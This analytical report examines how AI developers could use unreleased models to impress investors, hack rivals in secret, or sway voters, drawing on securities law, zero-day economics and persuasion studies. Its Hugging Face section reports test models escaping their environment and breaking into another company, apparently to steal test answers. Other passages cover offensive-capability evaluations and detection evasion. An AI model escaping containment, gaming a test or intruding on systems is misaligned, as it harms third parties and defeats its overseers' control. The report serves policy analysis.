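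This works only if the investor chooses the problems, because a developer with a mediocre model could pick ten that it happens to solve. In 2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He chose that exam because it requires more than repeating facts. That September OpenAI showed him an early version of GPT-4, which got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. Microsoft, already an investor, announced a much larger investment in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

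### How a demonstration could enlarge a lead

In theory, a demonstration to investors or chip suppliers can start a self-reinforcing cycle. Impressed investors provide capital, or a supplier moves the developer up the queue for chips. The developer uses the extra computing power to train a stronger model and to run more copies of its current one, some of which help with research. Its lead grows, and its next demonstration is more impressive.

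Anthropic made a version of this argument to investors in a pitch document that TechCrunch reported on in 2023. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which models build and train their successors. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, the core of its business plan is to close the loop, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

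The size of the effect depends on how much lead a developer can buy. Because a given level of performance takes about a third as much computing power each year, a developer with three times a rival's computing power can train today what the rival could train in a year. For a developer with k times as much:

extra lead in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(3)

Doubling its computing power would give a developer about seven and a half months of lead, but a better reception from investors would probably give it much less. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a demonstration had persuaded investors to pay 10% more for the same shares, the company would have raised another $8.1 billion. Its purchase and lease obligations for the year starting at the end of September came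 to $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Spending the extra $8.1 billion on computing would have raised that year's total by about 11%, which is worth a little over a month of lead.

That month could improve the next demonstration and attract more money. If each round of the loop added half as much lead as the one before, the total lead would level off at about two and a half months. It would grow faster and faster only if each round added more than the last. AI that could do most AI research might make that happen, since extra computing power would then also provide extra researchers. But the formula already gives a high estimate of the lead, because it assumes that all the extra computing power goes to training and none to serving customers.

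Time is also an obstacle, because a new data centre takes longer to build than a four-month lead lasts. A developer in a hurry therefore has to rent computing power that already exists. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and blamed this spending, along with donation costs, for its operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term computing cost it "significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. A developer could gain more from priority with a supplier than from extra money, because it can't buy chips that someone else has already reserved.

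### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, some running until 2045. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with rights to end the contract.

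If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the obligations due in that time, which don't include staff pay. Anthropic has large cash reserves, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion even before the listing. Over a longer period, though, it can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money, so it has a strong reason to impress investors.

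Much of the money will go to companies that compete with it. The table combines figures from Rijo; 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the October filing; and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's summary of what was public in June.

| Supplier | Anthropic's reported commitment | Supplier's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Gemini |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Nova |
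| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | MAI |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | Grok |

Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion.

### What developers have shown or hinted

Some investors have a contractual right to use unreleased models. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research for several years, including models meant only for internal deployment or research. These rights didn't depend on Microsoft being impressed by a demonstration of each model, but a right to use a model doesn't guarantee that the investor hears about it promptly.

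In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software. The group included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Anthropic's main suppliers could therefore try a model that the public could not. Anthropic announced the programme and said its purpose was security, and there is no public evidence that it traded access for chips.

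Other developers have raised money without a product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. It had released no model and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Reuters reported that its investors included Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer with a famous founder may get capital without revealing much, so a large investment is weak evidence that investors have seen something remarkable.

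On November 2, 2026, Anthropic gave investors a public hint by adding a passage to its prospectus about the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its progress. Reaching that point triggers further steps under the company's safety policy. Rijo quotes the company as saying it "may imminently meet" the definition of that point, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that it had not noticed some past accelerations in its research as they happened, and that no current model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic named no unreleased model and gave no test scores in the passage.

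Investors learned more a month later, when Kaplan's charts appeared. The shares had been trading for 15 days by then, and Anthropic already had at least two of the unreleased models in the charts when it added the passage to the prospectus. Anthropic didn't necessarily mislead anyone, because it had already written about an unreleased research version of Claude in August, and a model that nobody plans to sell may matter little to the share price. But people who bought shares on the first day knew less about the company's lead than people who bought in December.

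### What a private company can tell investors

The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register shares they offer to the public and publish a detailed prospectus. A company can avoid this by selling shares in a private placement, usually to wealthy people and institutions. It can show these investors an unreleased model and make them promise to keep it secret. OpenAI is still private and can raise money this way, although Parekh, in the newsletter post *AI* (2026), expects it to list its shares in 2027.

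A company can keep much of this privacy while it prepares to list its shares. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published the first public version almost five months later. During that time, US rules allowed it to meet privately with large institutions to see whether they wanted to invest, as long as what it told them did not contradict the prospectus.

### What changes when a company lists

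Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years.

Listed US companies have to follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. A company that deliberately gives material non-public information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must publish the information at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, it must publish promptly. One of the SEC's reasons for the rule was that managers could use such information to win favour with particular analysts or investors. An AI company that gave its favourite funds an early look at its next model would be using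 information in this way.

The exceptions to Regulation FD let a developer disclose a lot privately. The rule does not apply to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, according to the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations. They don't also have to promise not to trade, according to an SEC staff answer reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* (2009), though insider-trading law may still forbid it. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary business communications with suppliers, according to FindLaw's *New Regulation FD Prohibits Selective Disclosure* (2000). A supplier such as Google is harder to classify because it also owns shares, but a confidentiality agreement would usually exempt the disclosure anyway.

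Anthropic can therefore still show an unreleased model to a fund or a chip maker without telling the public. But now that its shares are listed, it can no longer do so casually, for instance at a dinner with shareholders who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Silence and half-truths

A developer that tells investors nothing about an unreleased model is usually safer than one that tells them part of the truth. The SEC's Rule 10b-5, which applies to private and listed companies, prohibits false statements about material facts. It also prohibits half-truths, which the Supreme Court describes as statements that "state the truth only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information (Baker and Dikkers, 2024, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*).

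That definition comes from a case about a subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure that stored large amounts of heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. A new international rule was about to cut demand for the fuel, and Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie for failing to disclose how much of the business depended on it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that investors can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required disclosure. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake, which is a pure omission, with one who admits only to having had dessert, which is misleading.

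A developer that calls a model "the best we have" while using a stronger one internally is making a false statement, though it could truthfully call that model "the best we sell". A warning that something could happen can also be a half-truth if it has already happened. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over that warning. Anthropic's warning that one of its models might soon cross the threshold would have carried a similar risk if the company had known that the model had already crossed it.

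A company can sometimes be penalized or sued for staying silent. Powell (2024) notes in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* that the SEC can still punish companies that break its disclosure rules. Buyers of newly listed shares also have a stronger claim than Moab did. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, they can sue if a company left a required fact out of its registration statement, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Faegre Drinker notes that the Court contrasted Section 11 with Rule 10b-5. Companies must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results, but no court has decided whether an unreleased AI model could count as such a trend.

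### What can go wrong for the developer

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have interests that conflict with its own. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that much of Anthropic's computing power relies on customers who are also competitors. If Google learned that Anthropic had made a breakthrough, it could put more of its own chips and staff into catching up. Nvidia doesn't sell a rival chatbot, but it has invested in several developers and earns more when many of them buy chips, so it has little reason to help one get far ahead.

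Every briefing also adds people who could leak. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking in any month, a secret shared with 20 people would have about a 45% chance of lasting four months. With 100 people, the chance would be about 2%. Anthropic's share offering had 22 underwriting banks, and involving that many firms is one reason for a developer not to disclose a sensitive model during an offering.

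A developer may be tempted to exaggerate to impress investors. In 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Because investors know that some founders exaggerate, an honest developer may have to reveal more than it would like in order to be believed.

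A developer's large orders can reveal that it has a powerful unreleased model, even if nobody discloses it. A sudden rush for short-term computing power might mean that the model is worth running at almost any price. Suppliers would notice first, and the public might learn of the orders from another company's filing. According to Augment, Anthropic's contract with xAI became public through SpaceX's filing while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential. But large orders can have other causes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so it needed far more computing power whether or not it had a remarkable model in reserve.

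### Would informed investors object?

An investor or chip supplier that knows about an unreleased model could withhold money or chips until the developer accepted an outside audit or limits on how it used the model. A developer with $70.7 billion of bills due in a year would have to take that demand seriously.

Investors have less power once they have paid. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives the company's founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and lets a separate trust choose most of the board. The company's strategic business partners mainly hold a class of shares with no votes.

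They also have less reason to object. Their shares gain value if the developer's lead lasts, and publicity could bring competitors or regulators. The confidentiality agreement that makes a briefing legal also requires them to keep quiet. Under SEC rules, such an agreement can't stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, but having a powerful model and not announcing it is not, by itself, a violation.

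OpenAI's history suggests that informed investors tend to side with management. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow, and other investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days. Microsoft had also known about GPT-4 for months before its release without telling the public. *The New York Times* later reported that Microsoft had tested the model in its Bing search engine in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. An investor might behave differently if it thought a developer was about to use a model against it, and suppliers with their own AI businesses have the most to fear from this.

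## Could a developer use AI hacking ability in secret?

A developer needs the agreement of investors and suppliers to get anything from them, but it can break into a computer without the owner's agreement. If an unreleased model were very good at finding flaws in software, its developer could use it to read a rival's plans or damage the rival's systems. This would be a crime. The developer could probably get into many networks, and a victim that noticed might not work out who was responsible. But each intrusion adds to the risk of being caught, so a few would be much easier to keep secret than hundreds. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has deliberately done this.

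### What an unknown flaw is worth

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) explain that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep their software up to date, because these organisations have already patched older flaws. A zero-day affects every computer running the flawed software, and attacks that use it can be hard to detect. Heartbleed, a flaw in a cryptography library used by millions of websites, could leak the sites' private keys. Many people suspect that attackers used it before it became public, but Ablon and Bogart knew of no confirmed case.

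A company's most obvious use for hacking ability is reading a competitor's secrets. Between 2013 and 2015, Ticketmaster employees trying to win back clients from CrowdSurge, a smaller ticket seller, repeatedly entered its computer systems using passwords from a former CrowdSurge employee. In 2020 Ticketmaster agreed to pay a $10 million criminal fine. An AI developer could look for a rival's training methods, prices for large customers or release dates without needing a disloyal employee to supply passwords.

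Stolen information can also give advance knowledge of events outside the industry, such as a merger or a government investigation. A company that knew a competitor's bid could offer slightly more, and everyone else would see an ordinary winning bid.

Sabotage is harder to hide because something has to stop working. Stuxnet, malware that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software. Security researchers found it in 2010, and two years later *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were behind it. Blackmail and other threats are harder still to hide, because they work only if the victim knows that someone can carry them out.

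### Disclosing, selling or hoarding

If an AI developer tells a software maker about a flaw, the maker can fix it and everyone who installs the update is safer. The developer improves its reputation and protects its own computers, but can no longer use the flaw against anyone who has updated. Reporting flaws also reveals something about the developer's model, since a company that reported 1,000 serious flaws in a month would show that it had a remarkable way of finding them.

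Selling a software flaw to a government or a broker usually leaves it unfixed, but the buyer learns where the flaw came from, or at least that someone has it. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over Android phones. A hundred sales at that price would earn $250 million, about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer therefore has little financial reason to sell.

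Hoarding software flaws reveals nothing until the developer uses one, but it leaves everyone who runs the software exposed, including the developer's own customers. Ablon and Bogart set out both sides of the argument over whether governments should disclose flaws. Disclosing one flaw makes people only slightly safer if software contains so many that another can always be found, or if flaws are so hard to find that nobody else is likely to discover the same one. But if there is any chance that an adversary will find the flaw, the harm could be severe enough to justify disclosing it at once.

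### What current models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Only Anthropic's staff, a few customers and members of Project Glasswing could use it. Glasswing let Anthropic's main suppliers and companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. This is a restricted release, in which a developer gives a model to chosen partners or governments but not to the public.

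In an academic test called ExploitGym, researchers gave each model 898 flaws that people had found in real software and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, while most of the other models managed fewer than 15 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

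Glasswing gave a head start to defenders chosen by Anthropic. A bank outside the group had to protect itself without the model that JPMorgan Chase was using. Choosing who gets a model for defense gives a developer power even if it never hacks anyone. Anthropic used that power openly and for a good reason, but other developers could use it to reward their partners.

Models have improved quickly since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network. It has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and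 an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

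The test ran without safeguards, which makes it less relevant to ordinary customers but more relevant to a developer, which can run its own models that way. A bigger limitation is that there was no security team, so the test couldn't measure whether anyone would have noticed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, is more informative about detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection barely rose, from 51% to 52%. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

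Developers may also keep a lead in hacking after they release a model. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help. In September 2026 the company said that Astra had reached that level and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

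### How long a hoard would last

Suppose a developer's model finds 1,000 zero-days and the developer keeps them all. Other people will find some of the same flaws, and their makers will fix them. If others find a fraction r of the remaining flaws in each period, then:

flaws left = 1,000 × (1 − r)^(number of periods)

Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 zero-days would still have 943 after a year. If rivals' models instead found half of the remaining flaws every four months, it would have 125.

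The table also includes two estimates of how long an average zero-day lasts, assuming that flaws disappear at a steady rate. The longer estimate is also from Ablon and Bogart, who used a different method to calculate it than they used for the 5.7%. The shorter is from Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who disputed their figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

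| Assumption | Left after four months | Left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Others find 5.7% a year | 981 | 943 |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 953 | 865 |
| Average life of one year | 717 | 368 |
| Rivals find half every four months | 500 | 125 |

Nobody has measured the rate in the last row, but there are reasons to expect AI to speed up rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers seldom found the same flaws because they used different methods and looked for different things. AI models trained on similar data may search in similar places. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If attackers are only months behind the developer, defenders are too, and they will use the same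 models to find and fix flaws.

The hoard would probably not keep halving, though. Rivals would find the easiest flaws first, so those left after a year would be harder to find. Others who find a flaw may also keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of hoarding worry more about spies who find the same flaw and don't report it. The developer could then still use the flaw, but so could the spies, and the developer might never know they had found it.

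Even 125 zero-days would be a formidable collection. RAND estimated in another report that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million, partly because it is uncertain how long the underlying flaws will last. A developer that kept its lead could also replace the flaws it lost. In the last row of the table, finding 500 new flaws every four months would keep the stock at 1,000.

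### The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI reported

A flaw in the mathematics of encryption could be worth more than any of these, because no single company can fix it. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years. Someone who broke a widely used method could read any message encrypted with it that they had a copy of, including old ones. They could do this on their own computers, so the people who sent the messages would have no intrusion to detect. Britain did this with Enigma, but it had listening stations to collect the messages, which an AI developer doesn't have.

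On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

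The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier, from the government. The National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti was surprised by the warning and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

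Outside experts can assess a developer's discoveries much better when it publishes its work. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On November 30 the company announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum standards, and independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the December discoveries were practical, because there was nothing to examine.

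Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason not to publish the details, which could have helped attackers before anyone had switched to safer methods. Both companies now aim to switch their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. But outsiders depended on the companies to decide whether to test their models for this ability, whether to report what they found, and whom to tell. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the dates nobody else can check how long they waited.

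Telling the government about a weakness first also doesn't guarantee that nobody will use it. The NSA protects US systems and breaks foreign codes, so it is one of the few organisations that could use a secret like this. There is no evidence that it or either company did so.

The announcement is evidence that two leading developers will give up a valuable secret. But they may have expected to lose it soon anyway. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", and each company's discovery made it more likely that others would find something similar. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, that would be an example of rapid rediscovery and would make the faster rates in the table more plausible.

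### How Hugging Face caught an intruder but not its owner

The best evidence on whether a victim could identify the developer behind an attack comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both with reduced safeguards. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model did most of the hacking. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

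The two companies' accounts show what each of them knew as the incident unfolded.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Receives an alert about the models' activity and lets the test continue | |
| July 5 | Finds that the models have taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down | |
| July 7 | Restarts its hacking tests | |
| July 11–13 | Does not notice the break-in | Intruders enter its systems, and it detects them by July 16 |
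| July 16 | | Publishes an account without knowing which model was responsible |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | |
| July 19 | Receives a new alert, but doesn't connect it with Hugging Face | |
| July 20 | Finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and reports them | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | Publicly identifies itself | |

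*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to July 16, based on a talk the company gave in August.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company caught the intruders with a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out real threats from the many harmless oddities in its records. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had to use a freely downloadable Chinese model because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. A developer has an advantage over a victim because it can run its best model without the filters that hinder the victim's investigation.

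Hugging Face worked out within days that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It suggested that the agents might be using an open-weight model or a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving, but did not mention an unreleased model. The attack's sophistication would not necessarily have narrowed the suspects to a few developers, because a commercially available model was capable of at least part of it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated one of the main break-ins, though without its usual safeguards.

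The companies made the connection only after OpenAI got in touch about the stolen credentials. Hugging Face then reported that the name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in its investigation. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16, so investigators might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI even if OpenAI had kept quiet, though nobody can know how long that would have taken.

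The models made no special effort to conceal that they belonged to OpenAI, and they took tens of thousands of actions, which gave Hugging Face plenty to notice. A deliberate intruder who wanted to stay hidden would try to leave fewer traces. Most victims would also be easier targets than Hugging Face, an AI company with its own monitoring system and the computing power to investigate.

This case shows that a victim can detect a frontier model's intrusion in progress within days and still not know who is running the model. It also shows that a developer can fail to recognise its own attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of them could have led it to respond sooner. A single case can't show how often victims detect or identify intruders, and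 this one is public only because the victim detected it.

The incident also gave developers a new cover story for a deliberate break-in. They could say that a test had gone wrong, which few people would have believed before July but might believe now. OpenAI's account is well supported, and the company asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. A developer that gave the same explanation without allowing outsiders to investigate would deserve much less trust.

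### What the law forbids

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access someone else's computer without permission. A first offence for commercial advantage can bring up to five years in prison, and victims can also sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access even if the intruder does no damage. Using an AI model to break in is no defence. An executive who told a model to find out a rival's prices, expecting it to hack the rival, could hardly claim that the break-in was unintentional.

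The US hacking offence requires intent, so prosecutors would probably struggle to bring a charge over an accident like the one at Hugging Face. A victim might still be able to sue for negligence.

Victims have no general right to hack back, so Hugging Face could not lawfully have broken into the attackers' computers to find out who owned them. The US act makes an exception for authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not for private companies. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's computers in some circumstances, but neither became law. A company can study its own records, ask other companies for help and go to the police. If the evidence points to a developer's private network, the company needs either the developer's cooperation or a court order.

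Keeping software flaws secret is usually legal. A developer can examine its own copy of a program, subject to copyright law and the licence terms, and US law does not generally require it to report what it finds. US government agencies face stricter rules under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh whether to tell the software maker about a flaw or keep it for purposes such as spying. Private finders don't have to go through any such process. EU law requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their own products, but this doesn't cover a developer that finds a flaw in someone else's product.

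A developer could therefore collect all 1,000 zero-days without breaking the law or telling anyone. It would commit a crime only if it used one to break into someone else's computer.

### Would developers be deterred?

An AI developer caught hacking a rival could lose many customers at once, because they trust it with confidential data. Its executives could go to prison. If exposure cut Anthropic's opening valuation of $1.5 trillion by a tenth, shareholders would lose $150 billion, which is probably more than any rival's secret would be worth.

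But deterrence needs attribution. A developer that expects nobody to identify it has much less to fear, however severe the penalty. An intrusion is worth the risk, in purely financial terms, if:

gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

If exposure would cost the developer $150 billion, a 5% chance of exposure has an expected cost of $7.5 billion, and a 0.1% chance has an expected cost of $150 million. A rival's training methods could easily be worth more than $150 million. The developer's decision therefore depends on its own estimate of the risk, and the Hugging Face case might lead it to underestimate.

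The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An executive about to lose a race with a rival might care more about winning than about the shareholders' losses. The Ticketmaster employees were not deterred from using a former employee's passwords to enter the systems of CrowdSurge, a competitor. The intrusions came to light because CrowdSurge's owner was already suing Ticketmaster over other matters. Ticketmaster's parent company paid $110 million to settle that case, and Ticketmaster is still in business.

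Deterrence works better against repeated use than against a single intrusion. If each intrusion independently had a 5% chance of exposing the developer, two would carry a risk of about 10% and twenty a risk of 64%. At that rate, even a developer with 1,000 zero-days would more likely than not be caught by its fourteenth intrusion. Investigators who solved one case could also look for the same methods in others, so a single mistake might expose them all.

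## Could a developer use AI to sway voters and lawmakers?

Unlike breaking into a rival's computers, trying to change people's minds is usually legal, and companies do it every day. An AI developer could use an unreleased model to persuade people in conversation, plan campaigns, draft material for its lobbyists, or invent supporters to fake grassroots opinion. The developer could also slant the answers of a chatbot that millions of people already use.

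Experiments show that AI can change many people's minds if they agree to talk about politics with it. It has been much less persuasive when it argued covertly, and there is little sign that it swung the 2026 elections. An unreleased model would probably help a developer most by advising the developer's own strategists and lobbyists, because outsiders never see that work. There is no public evidence that any developer has used an unreleased model in this way.

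### Persuading people in open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

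The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points |
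| 43 of the debaters, after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

The models seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

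Long, instant replies are an obvious sign of a machine, so a developer that wanted its model to pass for a human would have to slow it down. That would reduce the model's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, but the developer could still run thousands of copies at once.

Disclosing that the persuader is an AI may not make it less persuasive, though. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. A developer might therefore need to hide only whose interests the AI was serving.

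Most of the AI's persuasive effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or an effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study, found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A developer would do best to persuade people shortly before a vote or to keep talking to them, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

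It is also unclear how much changing people's opinions affects what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that work, note that the conversations that change opinions most aren't necessarily the ones that get people to act.

In the US part of a study of voters in three countries, a six-minute chat with an AI chatbot moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. But real voters have to be willing to talk to a chatbot before it can persuade them, which David Rand, one of the researchers, called a high bar (AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026)).

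In 2026, some campaigns tried to sway voters with chatbots that hold thousands of text conversations in a day (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

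*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. It also estimates that ordinary campaigning is easier to expand. The saving from using a chatbot is worth little to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

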